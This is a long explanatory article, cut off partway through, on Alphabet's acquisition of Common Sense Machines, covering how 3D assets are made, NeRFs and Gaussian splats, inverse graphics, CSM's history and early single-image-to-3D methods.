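# Alphabet's acquisition of Common Sense Machines

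## What Alphabet bought, and how computers represent 3D objects

Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, bought Common Sense Machines (CSM) in January 2026. CSM was a startup in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that built AI models for turning 2D images into 3D objects. According to Gunderson Dettmer (2026), the law firm that represented CSM, its product, Cube, turns a sketch, an image or a text prompt into a textured 3D model for use in games. The terms of the sale are undisclosed. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* puts the staff at around twelve and cites a report in The Information that the team was joining Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory.

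CSM sold a faster way to make *3D assets*, which are digital objects that a developer can place in a game, film, shop page or simulation. Meta (2025) estimates, in an article about CSM, that making one by hand can take hours or days. Artists do this work in programs such as Blender, Maya and ZBrush. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the stages of the work, so following one object through those stages is the easiest way to learn it.

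### A wooden chair, from drawing to game engine

Suppose an artist has a concept drawing of a wooden chair for a game. Poly Haven's *Simple Prop Workflow*, which describes how to model a wooden hammer, starts with reference photographs and real dimensions, then moves to rough blocks. The artist can follow the same order and build a first version of the chair from six boxes, one each for the seat, the backrest and the four legs. This is already a *mesh*, a surface made of connected polygons, which the computer stores as a list of corner points (vertices), the edges between them and the faces that the edges enclose. Each box has 8 vertices and 6 four-sided faces, so the chair has 48 vertices and 36 faces, or 72 triangles once the software cuts each face in two.

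The artist then models a detailed version, with rounded edges, dents and visible joints. This "high-poly" mesh can have millions of polygons. A game engine (the software, such as Unity or Unreal Engine, that draws the game and runs its physics) may have to redraw the whole scene sixty times a second, which leaves too little time to draw a chair in that much detail. So the artist builds a second mesh over the first, with fewer polygons. Artists call this step retopology, after *topology*, the arrangement of a mesh's polygons.

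Two meshes can have the same outline but different topology. If the faces run in neat rings around a chair leg, an artist can pick one ring and taper the leg there, but if the leg is a tangle of thin triangles, the artist more or less has to rebuild it. When a character's elbow bends, the mesh folds if its faces form orderly loops and crumples if they are tangled. Blender Studio, the production studio attached to the Blender software, typically rebuilds a model's topology after sculpting to prepare the model for shading, texturing, rigging and animation.

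AI generators have often produced meshes with many polygons. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025), which describes a website where people vote on generators' outputs, reports a median of 63,708 polygons across 1,606 mesh files. For *SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Meta's photo-to-3D model, professional artists built 1,000 meshes from photographs. The median mesh had 4,751 vertices, or about 9,500 faces if its surface is closed and made of triangles. The sevenfold gap is only a rough indication of how many more polygons generated meshes have, because the objects and purposes differed.

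The artist then adds colour. Because an image is flat, the artist first cuts the chair's surface along chosen seams and lays the pieces out on a square, like an unfolded cardboard box. This layout, the *UV map*, gives every vertex a position on the square in two coordinates, u and v (x, y and z already describe its position in space). The artist then paints an image, the *texture*, on the square. If the pieces for two legs overlap, a scratch painted on one leg also appears on the other. This is one reason why *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists a non-overlapping UV map among the conditions for using an asset without manual repair.

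With colour alone, varnished wood and cardboard would reflect light in the same way. A *material* adds images on the same UV map that record how rough the surface is, how metallic it is and which way it faces at each point. The artist computes the last of these, the normal map, from the high-poly chair and applies it to the low-poly one in a step called "baking". The engine then shades dents that the low-poly mesh does not contain. The colour image should contain only the wood's own colour. If it includes a shadow from a reference photograph, that shadow stays on the seat even when a player moves a lamp to the other side.

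A rigid chair can now go into the game. A folding chair needs a rig, and so does any character who sits on it. *Rigging* means fitting the mesh with a skeleton and giving every vertex a set of weights, one for each bone that moves it. In the usual scheme the new position of a vertex $v$ is

$$v' = \sum_i w_i\, T_i\, v$$

where $T_i$ is the movement of bone $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. A vertex at the crook of an elbow might take half its movement from the upper arm and half from the forearm. With poor weights, a turning limb pinches in the middle like a sweet wrapper.

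Last, the artist exports the chair and adds the simplified collision shape, mass and friction value that the engine needs for physics, so that the chair falls over when somebody shoves it.

How long the work takes depends on the budget and on how close the camera will get. RocketBrush, a studio that sells this work, estimates in its guide *3d prop object art costs explained* that the simplest props take a day or two, something like a door or a small machine takes three to five days, and an object seen in close-up often takes a week or more. A plain wooden chair presumably belongs at the low end. Chen and colleagues' artists, who made shapes without textures, took from five minutes to over five hours per shape, so the shape may be the quicker part, and a good share of that day or two probably goes on the later stages.

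The same is true of machines. *Sprint3D* (2026) timed each stage of a leading image-to-3D system and found that UV unwrapping alone took longer than all four of its generating networks together. Automated systems also still work in stages. *Hunyuan3D Studio* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, follows nearly the same order as an artist, with separate modules for the detailed shape, its division into parts, the light mesh, the UV map, the textures and the skeleton.

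### NeRFs and Gaussian splats

A mesh stores a surface, while two newer formats store how a scene looks from every direction. The newer formats are suited to using photographs of a real place to show it from angles that nobody photographed.

A *neural radiance field* (NeRF), a technique from 2020, is a neural network that stands in for the scene. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction, and its output is a density (roughly, how solid the scene is at that point) and a colour. To draw one pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at many points along it and adds up the colours:

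$$C = \sum_i T_i\,(1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i})\,c_i, \qquad T_i = e^{-\sum_{j<i} \sigma_j \delta_j}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ and $c_i$ are the density and colour at the $i$-th point, $\delta_i$ is the gap to the next point, and $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past everything nearer to the camera. A full-HD picture has about 2.1 million pixels, so at 100 points per ray the renderer queries the network some 207 million times for a single frame. Later versions reduce the work by skipping empty space, but Wu and colleagues still rate the method as computationally demanding compared with the ordinary drawing of triangles. A chair inside a NeRF also has no faces to select, no UV map to paint on and no surface for a ball to bounce off, so someone has to extract a mesh first.

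A *Gaussian splat*, a format from 2023, replaces the network with a long list of soft, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. Blobs can stretch, so a few flat ones can cover a tabletop. The renderer projects them onto the screen and blends them in order of depth, fast enough for real-time use.

In the votes that Ebert analysed, people slightly preferred the look of splats to that of meshes. Splats won 51.9 percent of their contests and meshes 49.7 percent, and when one generator, TRELLIS, competed in both formats, its splats ranked above its meshes. Lighting may explain part of this preference, since the site showed splats unlit, in bright colours, and meshes with shading. Ebert also notes that splats need substantially more computation and fit poorly into editing and animation tools.

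Researchers have animated splats by attaching them to the triangles of a rigged head mesh, which moves them as the face talks. Wu and colleagues cite one such system, FlashAvatar, which runs at more than 300 frames per second.

| | Looks | Editing | Animation | Cost of display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | Depends on textures and materials; responds to new lighting | Easy with clean topology | Standard, once rigged | Low |
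| NeRF | Photorealistic from new angles; original lighting usually baked in | Hard, no explicit surface | Hard without extracting a mesh | High |
| Gaussian splat | Photorealistic, often bright | Hard in standard tools | Possible when tied to a rigged mesh | Real-time, but above a mesh |

A *world model*, by contrast, predicts how a scene will look or change in response to actions. Many current ones generate video, so when the player presses "forward", the model produces the next frames. The results can look very realistic, but a chair in such a video exists only as pixels, and a developer who wants to use it in Unity still needs an asset. Wu and colleagues point out that these outputs do not break down into editable objects and come with no explicit guarantee of correct physics.

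### Why one photograph does not fix a shape

CSM's models start from a picture, and a picture leaves a lot out. In a simple pinhole camera, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ casts an image of height

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the distance from the pinhole to the sensor. Take $f$ = 50 mm. A chair 1 m tall, standing 4 m away, casts an image 50 × 1 / 4 = 12.5 mm high. A doll's-house chair 10 cm tall and 40 cm away casts one of 50 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 12.5 mm. More than the height matches. If the whole scene shrinks by a factor $k$, a point at $(X, Y, Z)$ moves to $(kX, kY, kZ)$, and its place in the picture is $f \cdot kX / kZ = fX/Z$, exactly where it was. Apart from focus blur and lighting, the two photographs are the same.

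This hardly matters for a single prop, since the artist can rescale it. But the same trade-off between size and distance applies to the parts of an object. A 45 cm rear leg 4.4 m away casts an image 5.1 mm high, and so does a 41 cm leg 4 m away. Each pixel fixes only a direction, so the point it shows could lie anywhere along that line without changing the picture. A front view of a normal chair could therefore also show a shallower one with shorter rear legs.

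Some parts are also hidden from the camera. From the front, you can't tell whether the rear of the backrest is carved or plain.

People can infer the hidden parts of a chair because they know what chairs look like. The artists who worked for Chen and colleagues filled the gaps by recognising the object, assuming symmetry where that was reasonable and considering what would be physically plausible. The model does something comparable with probabilities. Chen and colleagues write the problem as a distribution, $p(S, T, R, t, s \mid I, M)$, over the object's shape $S$, texture $T$, rotation $R$, position $t$ and scale $s$, given an image $I$ and a mask $M$ that marks the object's pixels. Many answers fit one photograph, and the model samples one of them.

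The standard tool for drawing such an answer is a *diffusion model*. In training, developers mix a real example $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions, and teach a network to work out what noise went in. To generate an object, the software starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it in steps, with the photograph as a guide. A different starting noise can give a chair with a different back. (SAM 3D uses a close relative of this method, flow matching.) The number of steps decides much of the waiting time. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AssetGen*, a paper on another Meta generator, cut the steps for the shape from 120 to 30.

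### Why 3D training data is scarce

A model learns what the backs of chairs usually look like from examples, and far fewer examples exist in 3D than as pictures. Image generators draw on collections of billions of pictures, while the largest 3D collection in Wu and colleagues' inventory, Objaverse-XL, has 10.2 million objects.

This is mostly because of the labour involved. Anyone with a phone can take a photograph in a second, and labelling one is quick too. Chen and colleagues' annotators, helped by software, took ten seconds on average to mark which pixels of an image belong to an object, a task called *segmentation*. Their professional artists took between 30 and 1,800 times as long to build the object's shape.

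Much of the existing 3D data is poor training material. Wang and colleagues started from licensed collections and discarded around 30 percent of the assets as duplicates or for extreme polygon counts, then roughly another 30 percent for faults such as stray backgrounds, broken geometry and objects lying on their sides. This left between two-fifths and half of the assets. Only about 3 percent of the assets contained any animation. Good materials are rarer still. Among the datasets with complete materials, Wu and colleagues list Google Scanned Objects, with about a thousand items, and ABO, with eight thousand household goods. They found no large dataset that labels the quality of a mesh's topology, which makes it hard to teach a model to distinguish a clean chair leg from a tangled one.

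Training a photo-to-3D model also requires photographs paired with the true shapes of the objects in them. *Trainspotting* (2026) notes that most object-level training data comes from renderings of synthetic assets or from captures made in a single session. Chairs in such renderings tend to stand alone in the middle of the frame, and Chen and colleagues report that models trained on isolated objects struggle when a real chair is far away or half hidden behind a table.

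To get around the shortage, they had people choose shapes instead of building them. Annotators compared six to ten candidate meshes for each object, spent about 80 seconds picking the best, and then spent another 150 seconds lining it up with the photograph. This produced 3.14 million usable shapes, but only about 100,000 textures. At first the candidates came from existing generators and searches of a shape library. Later most came from SAM 3D itself, which ended up supplying about 80 percent of the annotated data. When every candidate for an object was bad, the annotators could not fix them, and a small share of those cases went back to the artists.

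## From MIT research to the first product preview, 2015 to 2022

Tejas Kulkarni, who later co-founded CSM, spent his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on how a program can choose among the many scenes that could produce the same picture. In his approach, *inverse graphics*, the program treats an image as the output of a renderer (software that draws a picture from a 3D scene) and searches for the scene that produced it.

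The idea is much older than Kulkarni's work. MIT News' *Graphics in reverse* traces it to the early years of AI research, when Larry Roberts, an MIT graduate student, argued that deducing an object's shape from an image was the graphics problem in reverse. The reverse problem is harder. A renderer given the lamp, the chair and the camera can calculate the one right value for every pixel, but a brown patch in a photograph could be brown wood under a white lamp or pale wood under a dim orange one.

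### Choosing among scenes with Bayes' rule

Inverse graphics ranks the possible scenes by probability:

$$p(\text{scene} \mid \text{image}) \propto p(\text{image} \mid \text{scene})\; p(\text{scene})$$

*Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022) applies the same rule to light and colour, and cites a long line of work by cognitive scientists that treats human vision this way. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three scenes that could have produced the same front view of a chair.

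| Scene | p(scene) | p(image given scene) | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chair | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 99.9% |
| Shallow chair with short rear legs | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.1% |
| Stool | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | about 0.001% |

The term $p(\text{scene})$, the *prior*, is how probable the scene is before anyone looks at the photograph. A stool has a higher prior than a chair with stunted rear legs because stools are more common.

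The term $p(\text{image} \mid \text{scene})$, the *likelihood*, is how probable this photograph would be if the scene were real. The software estimates it by rendering the scene and comparing the result with the photograph. The ordinary chair and the shallow one produce the same picture, so they have the same likelihood and only the prior separates them. The stool has no backrest, so its rendering matches the photograph poorly.

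The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". To turn the products into probabilities, you divide each by their sum over all possible scenes, which is about 0.7208 in the table. The result, $p(\text{scene} \mid \text{image})$, is the *posterior*.

With real scenes nobody can compute that total. One of Kulkarni's programs uses about 800 numbers to describe a face, and even if each could take only two values, there would be $2^{800}$ faces to add up, a number with 241 digits. The software instead moves from scene to scene using the Metropolis-Hastings method. It changes something in the current scene, renders again and compares the new product with the old one. It keeps the change if the product has risen, and otherwise keeps it with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one (assuming that it is equally likely to try the change in either direction). It would keep a change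 from the ordinary chair to the shallow one once in 900 tries, since 0.0008 / 0.72 = 1/900. The total cancels out of the ratio, and in the long run the software visits each scene roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

### Picture

Kulkarni had already worked with Vikash Mansinghka and others on *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs* (2013), which combined a random scene generator, a renderer and a scoring rule in this way. Its method worked only on scenes with few variables, restricted shapes and little variety in appearance. Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues turned the method into a programming language in *Picture* (2015). The user writes a short program that produces random scenes of one kind, such as faces, and the language supplies the search.

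The face program starts from a statistical model that other researchers had built from laser scans. For each of four regions (nose, eyes, outline and lips), it picks 99 random coefficients for shape and 99 for texture. It then adds a random camera and light, and a renderer draws the resulting mesh. The program produces random faces unless it is given a photograph to match. In that case it compares the rendering with the photograph, both pixel by pixel and through the more abstract features that an image-recognition network extracts, then adjusts the coefficients and tries again. Because it compares features, the renderings don't have to be photorealistic.

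In the paper's notation, the search samples from

$$P(S \mid I_D) \propto \int P(S)\,P(X)\,\delta_{\text{render}(S,X)}(I_R)\,P(I_D \mid I_R, X)\,dX$$

where $S$ is the scene, $I_D$ the photograph and $I_R$ the rendering. This is Bayes' rule with one addition, $X$, which sets how much mismatch to tolerate, for example by blurring the rendering. The $\delta$ term only fixes $I_R$ as the picture that the renderer draws from $S$ and $X$.

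A search that starts from a random face wastes a lot of time on faces that look nothing like the photograph. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore had the program generate around 100,000 random faces beforehand and store each one's coefficients with its image features. Given a photograph, the program looked up the closest stored faces and tried variants of them. In the tests, about one step in ten used these lookups and the rest were ordinary adjustments. This mixture found better fits than adjustments alone, and found them faster.

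They tested the language on faces, human poses and solid objects. The pose test used about 50 images, including many of seated people with hidden limbs, and the program located heads, arms and feet more accurately than a detector trained on labelled pictures. MIT News reported a 50 to 80 percent reduction in error. Part of the improvement came from the program's prior, which allowed knees to bend only in natural ways and so helped when a leg was out of sight. Most of the program's failures were in the arms. The researchers say they chose the images to highlight the value of a graphics model, and that the other detector was much faster.

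The program modelled objects by rotating an outline around an axis. Its reconstructions matched models that experts had fitted by hand more closely than did those of SIRFS, a leading method for recovering surfaces from a picture. As the paper acknowledges, SIRFS had the harder task because it also recovers lighting and surface colour and assumes much less about the shape.

*Picture* received an honourable mention for best paper at the 2015 Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition conference, according to MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2015). Much of the attention went to the length of its programs, which were under 50 lines where conventional systems needed thousands. That comparison is somewhat flattering, because much of the knowledge was in the laser-scanned face model, a ready-made body mesh and a pre-trained network. The bigger limitation was that each kind of object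 needed its own program. A four-legged wooden chair, for example, is not a lathe-turned shape, so someone would have had to write a chair program before the software could interpret a picture of one.

Researchers later connected programs of this type to language. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), a phrase such as "at least two green cans" becomes a condition that a randomly generated tabletop scene must meet, and Blender renders the scenes that do.

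### A network that learned to render

In March 2015, a few months before the conference, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, had tried the opposite approach. Their network, DC-IGN, had no hand-written scene program and no conventional renderer. An *encoder* compresses a greyscale image of 150 × 150 pixels into 200 numbers, the "graphics code", and a *decoder* turns the code back into an image. Training minimises

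$$-\log P(x \mid z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z \mid x)\,\|\,P(z)\big)$$

where $x$ is the image and $z$ the code. The first part penalises a redrawn image that differs from the original. The second, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, keeps the codes close to a fixed bell curve. Bayes' rule is still in there: $P(x \mid z)$ is the likelihood, $P(z)$ the prior, and $Q(z \mid x)$ the encoder's approximation of the posterior. Where *Picture* searches afresh for every photograph, the encoder produces its answer in one pass.

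With ordinary training, information about which way a face is turned would probably be spread across many of the 200 numbers, so nobody could turn the face by changing just one. The researchers wanted unit 1 to hold the horizontal angle, unit 2 the vertical angle, unit 3 the direction of the light, and units 4 to 200 everything else about the face. To do this, they sorted the training images into batches of 20 in which only one of these things changed.

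Suppose a batch shows one face turning from left to right, and the encoder gives unit 4 the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for three of the images. Before the code reaches the decoder, the software replaces all three values with their average, 1.0. It does the same for every other unit except unit 1. The codes the decoder receives therefore differ only in unit 1, so it can reproduce the turn only by using that unit.

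The correction sent back through the network is divided in the same way. Unit 1 receives the usual error signal, while unit 4 is nudged towards its average. The nudge is proportional to the differences of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the researchers scaled it down to a hundredth so that it wouldn't outweigh the main signal. Over many batches, the encoder learns to give one face the same code in units 4 to 200 whichever way it is turned. Other batches keep the pose and lighting fixed and change the face. The researchers ran about ten of these for every batch of each other type, because the face itself takes far more numbers to describe.

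The researchers did not give the network the angles, but they did have to sort the images by which single property had changed, and photographs do not come sorted that way. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era*, a 2019 survey, classes the method as semi-supervised for this reason and notes that it relied on 3D collections of faces and chairs, from which researchers can render whatever variation they need.

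The face network trained on about 12,000 batches, or 240,000 images. Given one picture of a new face, it could redraw the face from another angle or under another light when the researchers changed a single number. An identical network trained without the sorting trick did much worse at rotating faces. The horizontal-angle unit jumped instead of changing smoothly at the point where a face looks straight ahead, as if the network handled left and right profiles separately.

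For chairs, the researchers used renderings of 1,357 models, each from 60 viewpoints, and held back about 150 chairs for testing. The mean squared error in reconstructing images of the test chairs was 0.000277 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about 1.7 percent of the range. Reconstructing an image is easier than showing a chair from a new side, and for rotation the paper gives only example pictures, with no score. Some of the chairs turn fairly smoothly, while others jump between a few views. One chair without arms was shown with them after rotation, because the input view did not rule them out.

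An artist could not have used DC-IGN's output, which was a small grey picture. Whatever the model had learned about a chair's shape was spread through its weights, so there was no mesh to export. Kulkarni and colleagues also pointed out that real scenes contain an unknown number of objects, which a code made only of continuous values could not readily represent. Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues made slightly more modest claims in the version published at the NeurIPS conference than in the preprint. They now wrote that the model "aims to learn" an interpretable representation and called the code "fairly disentangled".

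In 2015 Kulkarni had two methods. One recovered an explicit 3D scene, but it was slow and required someone to write a program for each kind of object. The other was fast and learned from examples, but it produced only pictures. A commercial 3D generator would need to produce a mesh, as the first method did, but as quickly as the second.

### The founders

Kulkarni earned a degree in electrical and computer engineering at Purdue University in 2010 before going to MIT, according to CBMM's *Tejas Dattatraya Kulkarni*. His adviser was Josh Tenenbaum, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences and a co-author of both 2015 papers. While a student, he spent a summer at Google DeepMind in London, according to a Meetup notice for one of his talks. He later became a senior research scientist there, working on deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to AI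 User Conference's *Tejas Kulkarni*.

Max Kleiman-Weiner was also Tenenbaum's student. He finished his doctorate in 2018, and his thesis, on the computational principles of human social intelligence, won the Glushko dissertation prize, according to MATS's *Max Kleiman-Weiner*. The Org's *Max Kleiman-Weiner* says he co-founded Diffeo, a software startup that Salesforce bought in 2019, and held a Harvard fellowship from 2018 to 2020. The two founders' connection goes back at least to 2015, when the DC-IGN preprint thanked Kleiman-Weiner for feedback. The publications listed on Kleiman-Weiner's own page, *Max Kleiman-Weiner*, are mostly about cooperation, moral judgement and neuroscience, and none are about 3D graphics, so CSM's graphics expertise presumably came mainly from Kulkarni.

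They started the company in Cambridge in 2020, the year given in Toyota Ventures' *Common Sense Machines*. Glasswing Ventures, which says it provided the first capital, names only these two as founders. The company's description of itself in Work With Indies' *Common Sense Machines*, a page on a games-industry jobs site, refers to "a group of PhDs and faculty from MIT" without naming anyone.

Sources also differ on who ran CSM. The Org lists Kleiman-Weiner as becoming chief executive in 2020, and an undated Hertz Foundation profile, *Max Kleiman-Weiner, PhD*, gives him the same title. Metacast's podcast *Creating 3D Worlds From Text & Images, with Tejas Kulkarni (CSM)* (2024), recorded on 25 January 2024, identifies Kulkarni as chief executive. Kleiman-Weiner most likely handed the role to Kulkarni between those dates, possibly because he became an assistant professor at the University of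 Washington. The date of the handover is not documented, so it is uncertain which of them was in charge when CSM showed its first product in October 2022.

### What "common sense" meant

CSM's name came more from the study of the mind than from graphics. According to MIT News's summary of a Boston Globe article by Aaron Pressman, babies come to understand the world by developing abstract models of it, and CSM was trying to add similar models to its 3D world builder. On this view, common sense includes expecting a chair to have a back that you can't see and to topple if shoved.

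In such a model, inverse graphics reconstructs the scene from a picture, and a simulator predicts what happens next. CSM's term for the combination, as given on Work With Indies, is "Real-to-Sim". The company wanted to use it to create synthetic worlds for testing autonomous systems, as well as product pictures and game assets. In Metavert's *Artificial Intelligence Livestream* (2025), Kulkarni said that almost a decade earlier he had begun to wonder what it would take for software to recreate the world, both the real one and fantasy ones. He said that this question and years of playing text-based online games eventually led to CSM.

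### CommonSim-1

On 17 October 2022, Common Sense Machines (2022) previewed CommonSim-1, which it described as a "neural simulation engine", and invited people to sign up for early access. The preview covered two different ways of using it.

In one, the user supplied as little as a single frame and a series of camera or body movements, and the model generated video of what would follow at 512 × 512 pixels. The company called this a world model, and it is one in the sense used earlier. It also loosely resembles the DC-IGN experiment, in which a network redrew a single picture from another angle, though each frame now had nearly twelve times as many pixels. According to the company, the same architecture could be trained for a camera, a robot or a car.

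In the other, the user uploaded a video of an object through a phone or web app, and CSM's servers turned it into either a NeRF or a mesh in a standard format that existing 3D engines could load. A "Hybrid Renderer" for Blender could show a photorealistic NeRF in the same scene as ordinary meshes with working physics. The user could also type a description and have the software place the captured object in new surroundings.

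As well as pictures, CommonSim-1 produced labels, including bounding boxes (rectangles around objects), masks and *6-DOF poses*. A 6-DOF pose gives an object's position in three coordinates and its orientation in three angles, which is roughly what a robot arm needs to pick the object up. Common Sense Machines said it had used its synthetic data to train vision systems for detection, segmentation and pose tracking without any human-annotated data or human-made models. The company said it had tested these systems on objects from grocery stores, warehouses, factories, laboratories and medical theatres.

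Software that places a chair in a scene at a known position and angle already has the chair's pose and can calculate which pixels it covers. Chen and colleagues' annotators needed ten seconds per mask. At that rate, marking one object in each of 100,000 photographs would take about 278 hours, while the renderer produces the same labels as a by-product of making the images.

CSM published no measurements of how well the trained systems worked. The announcement contains no accuracy figures, no named test set and no comparison with a system trained on hand-labelled photographs, which would be the most useful result to have. A detector that does well on renderings may do badly in a real warehouse, and examples on a company's own page can't rule that out. CSM also didn't give the model's size or explain its design beyond calling it a foundation model trained on public, internal and partners' data.

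The preview also did not offer the feature CSM later became known for, which was making a mesh from a single image. CommonSim-1 could turn a single image into video, but to get a mesh, the user had to film the object. This left the software much less to fill in, since someone who walks around a chair with a phone also records the back of it.

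## Turning one image into a 3D model, 2023 to early 2024

In June 2023, CSM announced a system that made a 3D model from a single picture, so users no longer had to film objects (*Any Image to 3D*, 2023). The system had to generate the back of the object, which the picture didn't show.

CSM said it started from a picture instead of a text prompt because a picture keeps more of an object's style than a sentence does, and concept artists already work from pictures. Anyone who has only words can first make a picture with an image generator such as Midjourney. CSM suggested artists could use the resulting 3D model directly or treat it as a rough first version to model over, like the six boxes of the wooden chair. It called the system the first of its kind in production and said it did significantly better than Shap-E, a 3D generator from OpenAI, but gave no measurements.

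CSM's product, Cube, went into public beta in late 2023. On 22 February 2024, the company announced a new model in *Controllable 3D World Generation from Any Input*. The model, built from scratch, turned an image into a textured 3D object within seconds. The same post introduced animation tools and a renderer for whole scenes. A successor to the model followed on 21 March.

CSM described the February model as a blend of diffusion models, transformers and NeRFs. It appears never to have published the architecture, so Cube's inner workings can only be inferred. The published methods of the period used the same three components, and CSM's manuals contain a few clues about which of those methods Cube resembled.

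### Three points on a ray

The NeRF is the easiest ingredient to work through by hand. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, calculate the colour of a pixel as a weighted sum of the colours at points along a ray:

$$C = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad w_i = T_i\,(1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i})$$

This is the earlier rendering formula, where $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past the nearer points. The bracket is the probability that the ray then stops at point $i$, so the weight $w_i$ is the share of the pixel's colour that comes from that point.

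Suppose a half-trained NeRF of a chair has a faint haze in front of the backrest and a pale wall behind it. The software samples the ray at three points, with a gap $\delta$ of 0.1 after each. The densities and colours are invented, and a single brightness from 0 to 1 replaces red, green and blue.

| Point | Density $\sigma$ | $1 - e^{-\sigma\delta}$ | $T$ | Weight $w$ | Brightness $c$ | $w \times c$ |
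|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 1 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.9 | 0.086 |
| Backrest | 20 | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.782 | 0.4 | 0.313 |
| Wall | 20 | 0.865 | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.8 | 0.085 |

The pixel's brightness is 0.086 + 0.313 + 0.085, or about 0.48. The wall is as dense as the backrest but has a much smaller weight, because only 12 percent of the light gets past the backrest. (The weights add up to 0.983, and the rest of the ray passes through everything.)

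If the photograph has a brightness of 0.40 at this pixel, the rendering is too bright. Every step of the formula is differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in each density or colour would change the pixel. It can then adjust them all slightly to reduce the error. With the haze gone and the backrest's density raised to 60, the rendered pixel has a brightness of 0.40.

Mildenhall and colleagues repeat this for rays from many photographs and train a separate network for each scene. They used 100 views for one example, a drum kit. The method fails with a single photograph, because a flat board with the chair painted on it would match that photograph perfectly. The software needs another source of information about the sides the camera missed.

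### DreamFusion and the dog with several faces

*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) got that information from an ordinary image generator, Google's Imagen, and needed no 3D training data. It starts with a text prompt and a NeRF with random weights, then changes the NeRF until its renderings from every direction look like pictures Imagen might have produced for the prompt.

In each round, the software picks a random camera position and light and renders the NeRF at 64 × 64 pixels. It adds random noise to the rendering and has Imagen, a diffusion model, predict what noise went in. The difference between the predicted noise and the real noise gives the direction of the update:

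$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w(t)\,\big(\hat{\epsilon}(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the NeRF's weights, $x$ for the rendering, $y$ for the prompt and $\epsilon$ for the real noise. The noisy rendering is $z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the noise that Imagen predicts in it. The factor $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts and is unrelated to the weights along a ray. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over noise levels and random noise. The last factor, $\partial x / \partial \theta$, is how much each pixel changes when a NeRF weight changes. Poole and colleagues call the method *score distillation sampling*.

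A single pixel shows why the difference is useful. If its brightness is 0.5, the proportions are $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$, and the noise is 0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. For the prompt "a dark wooden chair", Imagen's prediction might correspond to a clean brightness of only 0.35. The predicted noise is then (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.35) / 0.6 = 0.7, which is 0.2 more than the real noise. A positive difference means the pixel is too bright for the prompt, so the update darkens it.

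A strict derivation would include another factor for how Imagen's output changes with its input. Poole and colleagues left it out because it takes a lot of computation and is unreliable at low noise levels. Without it, Imagen only has to run forwards, and its weights don't change.

The procedure resembles Kulkarni's *Picture*, except that DreamFusion calculates a direction for each change instead of trying random ones, and needs no photograph.

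The method is still slow. One object takes 15,000 rounds, or about an hour and a half on a machine with four of Google's TPU chips. Each chip renders its own view in every round, which adds up to some 60,000 renderings per object. Rendering takes about half the time, and running Imagen takes the other half. The software starts from scratch for each object, so a second chair takes as long as the first. Poole and colleagues used the 64 × 64 version of Imagen, which limits fine detail, and expected that a sharper version would make the method impractically slow.

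The method can also put a face on both the front and back of a head. Imagen receives only one rendering at a time, and pictures of a bulldog usually show its face. Even a rendering from behind may therefore get a better score with a face on it. The dog then ends up with several faces, though each view looks right on its own. Researchers call this the *Janus effect*, after the Roman god with two faces.

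Poole and colleagues reduced the problem by adding "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the prompt, depending on the camera's position. Without these words and their other geometric aids, the prompt "a bulldog is wearing a black pirate hat" produced a flat dog with several faces. This version scored highest in the comparison on an automatic measure of how well unlit colour renderings match their captions, but they caught the fault by looking at the shape without its colours.

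In its June 2023 announcement, CSM described extra heads and parts as a common fault of 3D generators, especially those that work from text, and said its own system greatly reduced them. An input picture probably helps because it shows what the front looks like, but it does not show the back.

Score distillation also works from pictures. According to *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025), developers can swap the diffusion model, the type of prompt and the 3D format. *LRM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two systems from 2023 that started from a single image. Make-It-3D generated a caption for the picture and used it in score distillation. Zero-1-to-3 retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw the object in a given picture from a new camera position. With a generator like that in place of Imagen,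 the software can compare a rendering from behind with the back of the chair in the picture, instead of with chairs in general.

### From image tokens to a mesh in one pass

Hong and colleagues took a different approach with their Large Reconstruction Model (LRM), from Adobe Research and the Australian National University. They did the slow work once, in advance, by training a network. LRM is a *feed-forward generator*, meaning that it produces an object in one pass through the trained network, without a separate optimisation for each one.

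The network first cuts the picture into small patches and turns each into a *token*, a list of numbers that describes the patch. Hong and colleagues used an existing image network, DINO, for this step because its tokens preserve detail about structure and texture.

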